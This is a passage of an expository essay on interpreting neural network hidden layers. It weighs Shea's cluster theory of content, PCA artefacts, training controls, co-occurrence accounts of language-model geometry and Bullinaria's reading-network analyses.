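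Azhar, another philosopher, starts from the readout instead. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, explains the method. The output weights and a threshold divide activation space into regions, called polytopes, and every point in a region leads to the same classification. The meaning of a region is the class of input that contributes most to the mutual information between classes and regions, a measure of how much one tells us about the other. The contribution of class *x* and region *y* is

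*p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the proportion of inputs that belong to the class and fall in the region. Suppose that there are five inputs in each of two classes, and that one region contains all of the first class and one stray member of the second. The first class then contributes 0.37 to that region and the second −0.16, so the region stands for the first class despite the error. Shea deals with errors differently, by leaving misclassified inputs out when he identifies the clusters.

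Azhar defines the regions by the output, so they are certain to matter to it. But for the same reason, we may learn little from them beyond the output classification itself, whereas NETtalk's tree was attractive because it seemed to show an intermediate step.

### How clusters might explain correct answers to new inputs

For Shea, the main reason to give clusters a meaning is that trained networks often respond correctly to inputs they have never received. He cites several studies in which the activation vectors for new inputs fell into clusters that the training inputs had already formed. If so, the network is doing with the new inputs what it did with the old ones. But why should that keep producing correct answers? Shea's explanation requires four conditions:

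1. The network correctly classifies some inputs whose encodings differ from those in the training set.
2. These inputs fall into the same hidden-layer clusters as training inputs.
3. They do so because they share some property with those training inputs.
4. That property is relevant to the task.

When all four conditions hold, the cluster represents the property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that is causally or constitutively relevant to what the outputs represent. If a new input falls into the cluster without having that property, the network has misrepresented it.

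The last condition keeps the example in the table from being a counterexample to the theory. With the readout in the bottom row, the clusters differ in X, but X doesn't affect the output. Y does, but the members of each cluster don't have Y in common. On Shea's account these clusters therefore have no content, which seems right. The account also implies that no one can find a cluster's content from the tree alone, since the tree is the same when X does affect the output.

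One of Shea's examples is a network that Geoffrey Hinton trained to answer questions about family relationships. Its internal structure reflected age and nationality, which were not explicit in the training data. Another is Jordan Pollack's network for encoding the structure of phrases, in which verb phrases formed one cluster and prepositional phrases another. Shea also relies on NETtalk, but he misdescribes its output code. He says that each output unit stands for one speech sound and that nothing in the output marks vowels as a type. In fact, several output units stand for properties of vowels, such as height, which weakens the example.

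The third condition is the hardest to establish. Shea retells a story about a network that researchers trained to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It failed on a new batch of photographs because it had learned to distinguish morning light from afternoon light. The original pictures with and without tanks had been taken at different times of day. Shea says the researchers never published the work, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. An analyst who had only the original photographs might label such a network's clusters "tank" and "no tank" and find that the labels fit perfectly.

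Shea also passes too quickly over a simpler explanation, which is that a network can succeed on new inputs because their encodings resemble those used in training. He says the encodings cannot explain this success because the new ones differ from all those used in training, but they can differ and still be very similar. Van Gelder describes a well-known network that produced the past tense of English verbs, including irregular verbs it had not been trained on. It could get "bid" right because the input pattern for "bid" was close to those of other irregular verbs that behave in the same way. This explanation relies on similar inputs producing similar outputs and doesn't need hidden clusters. Shea could reply that similar spelling or sound is itself a shared property of the words. That is true, but the cluster may then add little to the similarity already present in the input code.

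Correct answers to new inputs and a tidy cluster tree are therefore not enough to show that a network meets Shea's conditions. This doesn't refute Shea, who says that how many networks meet them is an empirical question.

### Why principal components need extra care

Shea extends his account to principal components, because one cluster may be a sum of others. For example, if a network has clusters for "hairy", "pet" and "docile", the cluster for inputs with all three properties might lie at the sum of those clusters' vectors. A few basic directions could then account for many clusters, and PCA looks like a natural way to find them.

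Shea cautions that the same points always have other descriptions with the same number of dimensions. PCA selects one of these by its variances, but that doesn't make its directions meaningful. An analyst who gives each component a meaning anyway repeats the old mistake of giving each single unit a meaning. Shea therefore asks that most of the components correspond to regions that a cluster occupies. He allows an occasional exception, since a basic property might by chance never occur on its own in the training set.

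In the two-unit example, the first component passes through the centres of both clusters, but no cluster lies on the second, which runs along unit 2. By Shea's check, we would accept the first component and doubt the second. Yet with the readout in the bottom row of the table, the output depends only on the second. The check is a sensible guard against naming arbitrary directions, but like the proximity argument, it is weak because it does not take the readout into account.

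### Do the contents do any work?

Some critics doubt that this talk about meaning adds to the explanation. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) complains that connectionists constantly say that networks represent things without explaining what they mean. He asks which parts of the network represent, when in training they start to do so, and whether they can misrepresent. He also reports William Ramsey's suspicion that connectionists leave this unexplained because the notion of representation plays no explanatory role in their theories, a view Ramsey developed in a 1997 paper.

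Shea at least answers Stich's questions. On his theory, the clusters represent, they begin to do so when training has formed them, and they misrepresent when an input lands in the wrong one. He answers Ramsey's suspicion by arguing that a description without meanings can predict every output but cannot explain why the outputs are correct. Correctness depends on facts outside the network, so the explanation has to connect the network's states with properties of the inputs. This is a good answer, and it gives contents a place in the explanation of success, but it doesn't yet show that the clusters themselves cause anything.

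According to Shea, Daniel Haybron argued in 2000 that a network's input-output behaviour cannot by itself justify claims about the contents of its hidden layer. Haybron also asked how a piece of information can have effects of its own when the network stores all its information in the same weights. A similar worry applies to clusters. The activation vector and the weights already determine the output, so it is unclear what further effect a cluster could have.

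Shea replies that the same puzzle arises wherever two sciences describe one system at different levels. A computer treats every voltage from 0 to 1.4 volts, say, as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. The exact voltages cause the physical effects, but nobody concludes that the 0s and 1s explain nothing. On the more radical version of his proposal, all the activation vectors in a cluster likewise count as the same state.

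The comparison works only if the network, like the computer, ignores the differences within each group. Shea admits that it is inexact, because a vector's position within its cluster may matter to later layers. The top row of the table matches the computer, since moving the hidden state from A to B changes nothing and moving it from A to C reverses the output. In the bottom row, moving it from A to C puts it in the other cluster but leaves the output unchanged, so the cluster has no causal effect there. No general argument about levels can change that, and whether clusters have causal effects has to be settled separately for each network.

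Shea suggests a way to answer it, which he calls notional lesioning. The experimenter changes the weights so that the network loses the part of every hidden vector that lies along a chosen direction. If *a* is that direction, scaled to length 1, each vector *h* becomes *h* − (*h* · *a*)*a*. Shea predicts from his theory that the network will then perform no better than chance on inputs from the corresponding cluster and handle most others as before. Without the "docile" component, the network should treat a sample that it had treated as a hairy, docile pet as if it were only a hairy pet. In the two-unit example, removing the first component would turn every output in the top row into 0.5 and leave the bottom row unchanged. A failed prediction would count against the contents that Shea assigns.

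### Can two networks mean the same thing?

The longest philosophical dispute about these matters began with Paul Churchland, who held that a hidden state gets its meaning from its position in activation space. According to Shea, Churchland at first measured position against the axes of the space, which correspond to single units. In 1998 he proposed instead that a point's meaning depends on its position relative to other meaningful points and on its causal relations to features of the environment.

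Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1999 that if the dimensions of the space carry meaning, networks with different numbers of hidden units can never share a meaning. Each extra unit would add a dimension of meaning, just as "wet and drinkable and H₂O" means more than "wet and drinkable". They also argued that calling two states similar in meaning makes sense only if states can sometimes be identical in meaning.

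Churchland had based his new version on an experiment that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published in 2000. They trained networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, using between 1 and 96 input units, and gave the networks between 1 and 10 hidden units. After training, they recorded each network's hidden activation vector for every sample and measured the distance between every pair of vectors, a total of 196,251 distances per network. They then ranked each network's pairs from closest to farthest and scored how well the rankings of different networks agreed, from 1 for the same order to −1 for opposite orders.

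The scores were high for all the networks with at least three hidden units, whatever the encoding. Comparisons of the input layers did not give high scores, so the agreement did not simply come from the inputs. The method ignores the axes, so the rotated version of the two-unit network would score 1 against the original despite its different weights.

This is a strong reply to Fodor and Lepore's point about dimensions, because networks with different numbers of units can clearly arrange the same samples in the same way. Shea adds that their objection assumes each unit contributes a meaning, which he has already rejected. He agrees with them about identity, but says his theory allows for it. Two clusters have the same content if the theory assigns them the same property, even if the networks have little else in common.

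Shea is more careful than Churchland about what the score measures. Two networks can score highly without having any clusters, and clusters with the same content can be arranged differently and so produce a low score. He cites work by Michael Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements. For networks that do form clusters and give the same outputs for the same samples, he takes a high score to be sufficient evidence of shared content, but not necessary.

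The restriction to networks with the same outputs matters because, without it, the networks in the top and bottom rows of the table would score a perfect 1, although one responds to X and the other to Y. Laakso and Cottrell's result therefore supports Shea's third requirement (that different networks can share a description) much better than the second (that the description captures how they work).

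Townsend extended the method to a wider range of networks. He trained some to classify the hue of a colour, others its saturation and others its lightness, all from the same kind of measurements of reflected light. Networks trained on the same task developed similar arrangements even when their designs differed. The arrangements depended on the task and were not just a compressed copy of the input. They also matched independent descriptions of how hues, saturations or lightnesses relate to one another. Networks that recognised faces also developed similar arrangements to one another if their hidden layers were large enough, but Townsend could not say whether these matched human judgements of similarity.

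Townsend concludes that these results favour Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie's account over both Shea's and Azhar's. They hold that hidden states represent things as a map does, because the relations among the states mirror relations among the things they stand for. This accounts for more of the observed structure than clusters do, since it uses the distances between groups as well as the groups themselves. But Townsend also reports that the structure includes content the networks don't use. A resemblance that a network doesn't use can't explain its output, so the map theory, like the cluster theory, needs evidence about the readout.

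Shea's theory also depends on the claim that training creates the clusters. He counts it as an advantage that a network with random weights has no clusters and therefore no representations, and in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content* he says that NETtalk had no relevant clusters before training. Running the same cluster analysis on an untrained network would test such a claim. If the same groups appeared there, Shea could no longer say that training had created them, though he could still deny that they had any content, because a random network doesn't perform the task.

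## Could the same structure appear without the network having learned it?

Finch and Chater produced trees resembling Elman's without using a network. They worked from a large corpus of text from electronic news discussion groups. According to Thornton, they counted how often particular words appeared before or after each common word, within a window of five words, then used cluster analysis to group words with similar patterns of neighbours. The groups corresponded closely to the categories of grammar and meaning, and Thornton thought some of the results improved on Elman's.

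Thornton concluded that cluster analyses like Elman's describe the environment in which the networks were trained and "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question". This is hard to deny for Elman's own corpus. His sentence templates had slots for categories such as "human" and "food", so anyone could have found those categories by tabulating which words follow which.

Finch and Chater instead drew a conclusion about the network. They thought their work showed that Elman's kind of network successfully samples these word-sequence statistics. Thornton even says that they had in effect supplied a theory of what the network computes, though not of how it does so. This is close to what Clark hoped to get from a cluster analysis, except that it comes from the text rather than the hidden layer. But a matching tree is weak evidence for such a theory. Counts over shorter or longer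 windows might give much the same tree, in which case we couldn't use the tree to tell which of these statistics the network has picked up.

One can also reply to Thornton that a network that has absorbed a statistic has still learned something. Neither Elman's input code nor the prediction task forced "woman" and "girl" to lie close together in the hidden layer. If training brought the two words together, that is a fact about the network that counting neighbouring words could not have established.

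### How a hidden layer takes on the structure of its data

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out how this can happen in deep linear networks, which have a hidden layer but only linear units. Two linear steps in a row amount to one, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute. It does change how the network learns, and the equations for that learning have exact solutions.

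Their network receives an item, such as "canary", and has to output the item's properties. Here is a small table of the kind they use:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A method called singular value decomposition splits any table *Y* into a sum of modes:

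*Y* = *s*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *s*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each mode pairs a pattern over the items, *v*, with a pattern over the properties, *u*. Its singular value, *s*, measures how strong the pairing is. The strongest of this table's four modes treats all four items alike (*s* = √7, or about 2.65). The second separates the animals from the plants (*s* = √3, or about 1.73). The third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose (both *s* = 1).

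Saxe and his co-authors show that a network that starts from small random weights learns the strongest modes first. The time it needs for a mode is about

(τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε)

where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is the mode's small initial strength. Apart from the logarithm, then, a mode half as strong takes twice as long. Without a hidden layer the time is τ ln(*s*/ε), and the network learns all the modes at nearly the same time.

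After training, an item's position along the hidden-layer axis for a given mode is √*s* times its entry in *v*. The whole arrangement may be rotated, but as we saw with the two-unit network, rotation affects neither method, so we can calculate what an analyst would find. Centring removes the first mode, because it is the same for every item. The first principal component then separates animals from plants and accounts for 1.73/(1.73 + 1 + 1), or 46%, of the variance. The other two modes account for 27% each. The cluster tree joins the canary to the salmon and the oak to the rose at a height of 1.41, and joins the two pairs at 1.65.

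Clustering the columns of the table itself gives the same pairs, which form at a distance of 1.41 and join at 2. An analyst who had only the training data could therefore have drawn the tree, which illustrates Thornton's point.

But the match between data and hidden layer depends on the size of the network's initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found that networks starting from different small random weights ended with nearly identical similarities between items in their hidden layers. Networks starting from large random weights learned the same function, but those similarities differed between networks. So a tree in the data does not guarantee a tree in the hidden layer, and we learn something about the network when we find one there.

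The structure need not be obvious in the data either. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues hid three categories in a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features. Nothing was visible by eye, but the network's hidden layer formed three clusters. Their theory gives a threshold for this. Suppose that a category covers *K*ₒ of *N*ₒ items and *K*_f of *N*_f features, and that its features occur with probability *p* in its members, against a background probability of *q*. The network picks the category up only if

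[(*p* − *q*)²/(*q*(1 − *q*))] × *K*ₒ*K*_f/√(*N*ₒ*N*_f)

exceeds 1. If the bracket equals 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features comes to 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, and is learned.

The theory strictly covers only linear networks, but it reproduces the sequence seen in an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

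### Circles and trees in language models

If you plot the leading components of a language model's vectors for the twelve months, the months form a circle in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives this circle from counts of which words occur together.

They start from word2vec, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed vector. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*ᵢ the probability of word *i* alone. Earlier work had shown that the leading components of word2vec's vectors are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix with the entries

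*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance. Karkada and colleagues assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and they show that Wikipedia text fits this assumption fairly well.

The four seasons are enough to see why a circle follows. Suppose that each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.2 with the opposite one:

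| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn, gives (0.8, 0, −0.8, 0), so this contrast is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.8. The contrast between summer and winter is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. After centring, the only other component has an eigenvalue of 0.2. A plot of the two leading components therefore puts the seasons at the corners of a square, in the order of the year. With twelve months, the two leading components are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year, so the months lie on a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

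These predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models. Karkada and colleagues then removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia matrix, which covered 25,000 words. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which is ambiguous), because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". A handful of these seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

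Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, do the same for hierarchies of concepts. They use WordNet, a database that links nouns by "is a" relations, such as "an owl is a bird". Words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur together in text. They prove that if this tendency falls off steadily with distance, the leading components separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. For a small taxonomy of organisms, one component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

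They checked this on word2vec and on Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In Gemma, they analysed the unembedding vectors, the weights that turn the model's last activation vector into a score for each word. They sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each of many starting words. In both systems, the leading components matched the theory much better than when the vectors were randomly shuffled among the words.

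Other researchers had explained the same geometry by its usefulness. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that a model's vector for "bird" consists of its vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it, so that changing from bird to fish leaves the animal part the same. They found that such refinements are close to perpendicular. But Nava and Wyart got nearly perpendicular refinements from vectors built from their co-occurrence formula, without using a language model. Nearly perpendicular refinements are therefore poor evidence that a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

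Nava and Wyart go further and conclude that function does not drive the organisation. I don't think their evidence is enough to show this.

Karkada and colleagues' proofs concern word2vec, and the match with Gemma is only a resemblance. A model trained to predict words might learn the same arrangement because it helps with prediction. Co-occurrence counts also can't fully account for the arrangement inside a language model. Karkada and colleagues report that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which a fixed table of word counts cannot explain.

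### Clusters before training

An untrained network's hidden states can form clusters even though it has learned no statistics. For example, a recurrent network might have a single linear hidden unit that multiplies its previous output by 0.3 at each step, then adds 1 if the current symbol is *a* or subtracts 1 if it is *b*. After a long string, its output lies between 0.57 and 1.43 if the last symbol was *a*, and between −1.43 and −0.57 if it was *b*. Long strings ending in *aa* give outputs above 1.17, while those ending in *ba* give outputs below 0.83.

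A cluster tree of these states would divide the strings by their last symbol, then by the symbol before it, and so on. Any weight between 0 and 0.5 would give the same tree as 0.3. The clusters come from the network's fading memory, which it has before any training. In 2004, Tino, Cernansky and Benuskova reported meaningful clusters in untrained recurrent networks.

Something similar could have happened in Elman's network. Suppose that its weights are small and random, so that its units behave almost linearly. The average hidden vector for a word *w* is then roughly

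*u*_w + *Rm*_w

plus a constant that is the same for all words. Here *u*_w is the list of weights from the word's own input unit, *R* holds the weights from the context units, and *m*_w is the average hidden state just before the word appears. The random *u*_w put all the words about equally far apart. But nouns follow much the same words as other nouns, so their *m*_w are similar, and this brings their averages slightly closer together. A tree may then group the words by category although the network has learned nothing.

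This algebra expresses Tony Plate's worry. It also shows why Elman's check on the individual vectors doesn't resolve it, since the same shift is present in each vector before any averaging. The size of the shift depends on *R*, and with very small context weights it would be too small to detect. We would need to run the network with Elman's own starting weights to find out how much of his tree was present before training.

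Networks without recurrence have a version of the problem too. If the weights into *p* hidden units are random, with mean 0 and variance σ², then for two inputs *x* and *x*′ the expected squared distance between their weighted sums is

*p*σ²‖*x* − *x*′‖²

A wide random layer thus roughly copies the distances between the inputs, and any clusters in the input code reappear in the hidden layer.

In NETtalk, all the sounds of "a" have the same letter in the middle of the window, so even an untrained network should tend to place their averages near one another. This would produce the grouping of vowels by letter that the target code could not explain. The input might also contribute to the main split between vowels and consonants, because the letters next to a vowel are more often consonants, and averaging preserves this difference. Only a test could show whether this would be enough to put vowels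 and consonants on separate branches.

Shea's claim that clusters arise only through training is therefore risky. He could reply that clusters present before training have no content, but then training would no longer create the vehicles of content. That would weaken one of the main attractions of his theory, its explanation of how new representations develop.

The same reasoning applies to transformers. Attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, mixes the vectors of earlier tokens into the current token's vector even when its weights are random, so averages over many contexts could again group words by category. Word2vec's vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors, however, are weights that start as random numbers unrelated to word meaning, so a WordNet tree among them has to come from training.

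### Waves that nothing in the system produces

PCA can also contribute a pattern of its own, most easily when the rows of the table follow one another in time. Suppose that a point moves one unit in each of three perpendicular directions, one after the other. It never turns back. These are its positions and their coordinates on the three principal components:

| Moment | Position | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
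|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0, 0) | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0) | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 4 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Component 1 carries 68% of the variance and is a steady trend. Component 2 carries 20%, and it falls and then rises to where it began. Plotting one against the other gives an arch. The first and last positions have the same value on component 2 but are the two farthest apart, so an analyst who took component 2 for a state that the system leaves and later returns to would be mistaken.

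Longer walks give smoother waves. In a space with very many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the squared distance between two moments is proportional to the number of steps between them. That alone determines the components. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) contains the derivation: after *t* of *n* steps, the walk's coordinate on component *k* is proportional to

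cos(π*kt*/*n*)

A simulated random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions fitted the formula very closely. The variance of component *k* falls off as 1/*k*², so the first component carries about 61% of the total and the second about 15%. The walk therefore appears to have a simple structure, even though its steps are random. The arch appears because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, which makes component 2 a parabola when plotted against component 1. Other pairs of components give looped figures called Lissajous curves.

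Principal components of smooth data look like waves because neighbouring moments are alike. A direction with a large variance must therefore be one along which the data change slowly. The slowest change is a trend from one end to the other. The next component must be uncorrelated with that trend, and the slowest curve that meets this condition goes down and comes back up. Each later component has one more turn.

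PCA can also produce oscillations from data that don't wander at random. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Shinn showed that this happens with smooth, brief signals that are shifted in time relative to one another. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), a commentary on Shinn's work, calls such results "hallucinations" and notes that smoothness and small time shifts are common in brain recordings.

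*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* contains a worked example with a population of neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal *z*(*t*). Neuron *i* responds with strength *a*ᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, so its activity is

*a*ᵢ*z*(*t* + τᵢ) ≈ *a*ᵢ*z*(*t*) + *a*ᵢτᵢ*z*′(*t*)

Without the shifts, a single bell-shaped component would describe everything. The shifts add a second, wave-shaped component that follows the slope of the bell, *z*′, which is positive on the way up and negative on the way down. The paper uses this example to argue that two components found in recordings from a memory task were probably artefacts.

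These components correctly describe the covariances, but very different systems can have the same covariances. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with three sets of points that have the same principal components: one round cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur.

An analyst can fall into the same trap when following an activation vector through the layers of a transformer. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the vector takes a kind of walk. PCA would draw an arch even if this walk looked random, and *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that in that case the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

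Elman's best result is fairly safe from this objection. He compared two sentences at the same word, and smoothness over time can't explain why "boy who boys chase" and "boys who boys chase" lie apart at each step. In the circle of months, the order of the months and the closeness of December to January come from the text. But PCA produces a cosine and a sine from any data with ring-like similarities, so these are not further evidence that the model represents the year as a pair of waves. Similarly, the bend in the curve of historical years does not show that the earliest and latest years have something in common.

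### Controls that separate the sources

To find out what the architecture contributes, the analyst repeats the analysis on the same network with random weights, preferably several sets of them. The inputs and the averaging must stay the same, since averaging alone may bring out the categories. It's also better to compare how strong a pattern is before and after training than to check only whether it is present. If a distinction accounts for 5% of the variance before training and 40% afterwards, training has greatly strengthened a distinction that was already there.

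Waves need a different control, because shuffling the values within each column of the table separately is too weak a test. *PCAtest*, a software package for checking the significance of principal components, uses this shuffle to show what PCA would return for uncorrelated variables. But if the rows are moments in time, shuffling destroys the smoothness along with the correlations. Almost any smooth recording will then have stronger leading components than its shuffled version, so its phantom waves will look significant.

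Phase randomisation keeps the smoothness of each unit's time series. *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* describes two versions. In both, the analyst splits each series into waves of different frequencies, shifts these waves by random amounts and adds them up again. Each series keeps its autocorrelation, which is how closely its values resemble earlier ones. If the analyst applies the same random shifts to every unit, the covariances between units also stay the same, so PCA returns the same components and this version is no use as a control here. If the analyst uses separate shifts for each unit, the relations between the units disappear. If the leading components are still slow waves after that, smoothness is enough to explain them.

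To check whether the structure comes from the data, the analyst can cluster the training statistics, as Finch and Chater did, and see whether the same tree appears. A match shows where the network could have learned the tree, but not that it failed to learn it. A stronger test is to change the statistics, retrain the network and see whether the hidden layer changes too. Removing the month pairs from the Wikipedia matrix was a test of this kind, and it ruled out the most obvious source of the circle.

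| What the analyst does | What stays the same | What it means if the pattern remains |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the trained weights with random ones | Architecture, inputs and averaging | Training was not needed to produce it |
| Randomises the phases separately for each unit | Smoothness of each unit's activity | Smoothness is enough to produce it |
| Shuffles the labels of the points | The points and their components | The label would have fitted by chance |
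| Analyses the training statistics instead of the activations | The data | The network could have taken it from the data |
| Changes one statistic and trains again | Architecture and the rest of the data | That statistic was not needed to produce it |

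## Does the network use the distances and variances that the analyst measures?

Controls with random weights or shuffled data help show whether training produced a pattern. They can't show whether the pattern affects the network's output, because that also depends on the readout.

In the two-unit example, the output can depend on Y alone, although Y accounts for only 10% of the variance. For example, a linear output unit with a weight of 0 from unit 1 and 1 from unit 2 outputs 1 when Y is present and −1 when it is absent, whatever X is.

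### Changing the variance without changing the function

If we multiply unit 2's incoming weight by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, unit 2 outputs 10 or −10. The output unit multiplies this by 0.1, so the network's answer stays the same for every input.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of unit 1 (follows X) | 9 | 9 |
| Variance of unit 2 (follows Y) | 1 | 100 |
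| Share of variance carried by Y | 1/10, or 10% | 100/109, or 92% |
| Top fork of the cluster tree | X | Y |
| Outputs for A, B, C and D | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

An analyst who compared the two hidden layers would conclude that one network mainly represents X and the other Y, although both compute the same thing.

There are many such pairs. If *w* is the list of output weights and *M* is any matrix that has an inverse, then

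*w* · *h* = (*M*⁻¹ᵀ*w*) · (*Mh*)

so a network can transform its hidden vectors by *M*, undo the change in the readout and give the same output. The rotation in the first version of this example left all the distances alone, but most choices of *M* change them. The results of PCA and cluster analysis therefore depend on how the network happens to divide the work between the weights before the hidden layer and those after it.

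Rescaling also works exactly in many nonlinear networks. The rectified linear unit, a common modern unit, outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 multiplies its output by 10. With S-shaped units, rescaling works only approximately.

Standardising the columns would make the two hidden layers in the table look identical. But it would also give X and Y equal shares of the variance, even though the output depends only on Y.

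Training may not divide scale between the layers arbitrarily. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, a mode of strength *s* is scaled by √*s* in the hidden layer and by another √*s* in the output weights. A mode with more variance in the hidden layer therefore also has a larger effect on the output, which is a fair argument for taking variance seriously. This result relies on linear units and small initial weights, though, so we still need to check other trained networks.

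### Exception words in the wrong clusters

Bullinaria could check his cluster trees against what his 300-unit reading network did. The network correctly pronounced all of its training words, including irregular ones, and 98.8% of a standard set of 166 made-up words.

He built a tree from 72 examples of the letter "i". The tree followed the rule that a final "e" lengthens the vowel before it, so at first it seemed to separate the long sound, as in "mine", from the short one, as in "disk". But it put "give", which has a short "i", among the long ones, next to "gibe". It put "pint" among the short ones, with "tint", and did the same with the whole family of "find", "kind" and "mind". The tree missed these exceptions, which the network had learned along with the rule.

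The tree showed the distances correctly. "Pint" lies close to "tint" in activation space, presumably because the two are spelled so similarly. But treating the main branches as the network's classification of sounds would be a mistake.

Bullinaria's explanation is that the network does not use Euclidean distance. He adds that there was little clustering. The distances between the 72 points averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of only 0.8, so most pairs were about equally far apart.

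The first two principal components separated vowels, consonants and silent letters in the averages for each letter-to-sound correspondence, but among individual words, "give" and the "find" family were again in the wrong place. The first three components together account for only about a quarter of the variance in this network, so much of what distinguishes the exceptions could lie in the remaining components.

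Spare hidden units are not the whole explanation. Bullinaria trained another network with only 30 hidden units, about as few as the task allows. Its first three components accounted for 17.4%, 11.7% and 8.6% of the variance, or 37.7% in total. The exception words still fell in the wrong clusters.

### Finding a direction for any grouping

An analyst who knows which words have a long "i" and which have a short one can use discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates them. The method chooses the direction along which the largest share of the variance is between the groups rather than within them, so a score of 1 means that all the points in each group have the same position along that direction.

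With 160 words, Bullinaria got a score of 1.0000. He then assigned the same words to two groups at random and again got 1.0000.

With all 511 examples in the training data, the true groups scored 0.98 and random groups 0.61. Despite this apparent improvement, the direction failed to classify new words that the network itself pronounced correctly. Bullinaria therefore generated 14,766 words and made-up words, and the score for the true groups fell to 0.83, with a large overlap between them. He then adjusted the direction step by step until it classified all 14,766 correctly. Even then, most words near the boundary were not those for which the network's output was least clear-cut. The same procedure also separated training words that had been put in random groups, although it could not do so in the 30-unit network.

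Geometry accounts for these results quite well. In *p* dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to *p* + 1 points into two groups in any way, unless the points line up in some special way. A random split is nearly always possible until the number of points gets close to 2*p*. That limit is about 60 for a layer of 30 units and about 600 for a layer of 300, well above the 511 training examples. So in a wide layer, a direction that fits a label perfectly may show only that the layer has many dimensions.

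### Projecting onto the network's own weights

Bullinaria's remedy was to use the directions that the network itself had learned. For each speech sound *j*, he calculated

*z*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*h*ᵢ − θⱼ

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from hidden unit *i* to the output unit for that sound and θⱼ is the output unit's threshold. This is the sum that the output unit receives before it applies its S-shaped function. The sound is on if *z*ⱼ is positive and off if it is negative. The network had 38 such directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, and he could plot any two of them together.

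On the plot for long and short "i", "pint" lies on the correct side but close to the border. So do "hive" and "wind", whose spellings are also poor guides to the vowel. The plot therefore shows that the network gets these words right, but only by a small margin.

The directions from discriminant analysis were only weakly related to the network's own. The angle between them was 113 degrees before the step-by-step adjustment and 63 degrees after it, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. In the 30-unit network, the corresponding angles were 24 and 3 degrees.

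Discriminant analysis also favors directions along which each group is tightly packed, which the network doesn't require. The network's own direction scored only 0.72 because each group was widely spread along it. An S-shaped output unit gives almost exactly 1 whether its sum is 10 or 20, so training does little to bring those points together. Much of the variance can therefore be irrelevant to the output, even along the direction the network uses.

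Bullinaria's plots also helped explain errors. When he weakened all the weights by the same factor, the points drifted across the plot roughly in parallel, and those nearest a border crossed it first. These were mainly uncommon exception words, which the network then pronounced as if they were regular. People with surface dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow brain damage, make the same kind of mistake. The cluster tree doesn't show this pattern, since it puts "pint" in the wrong group even before any damage.

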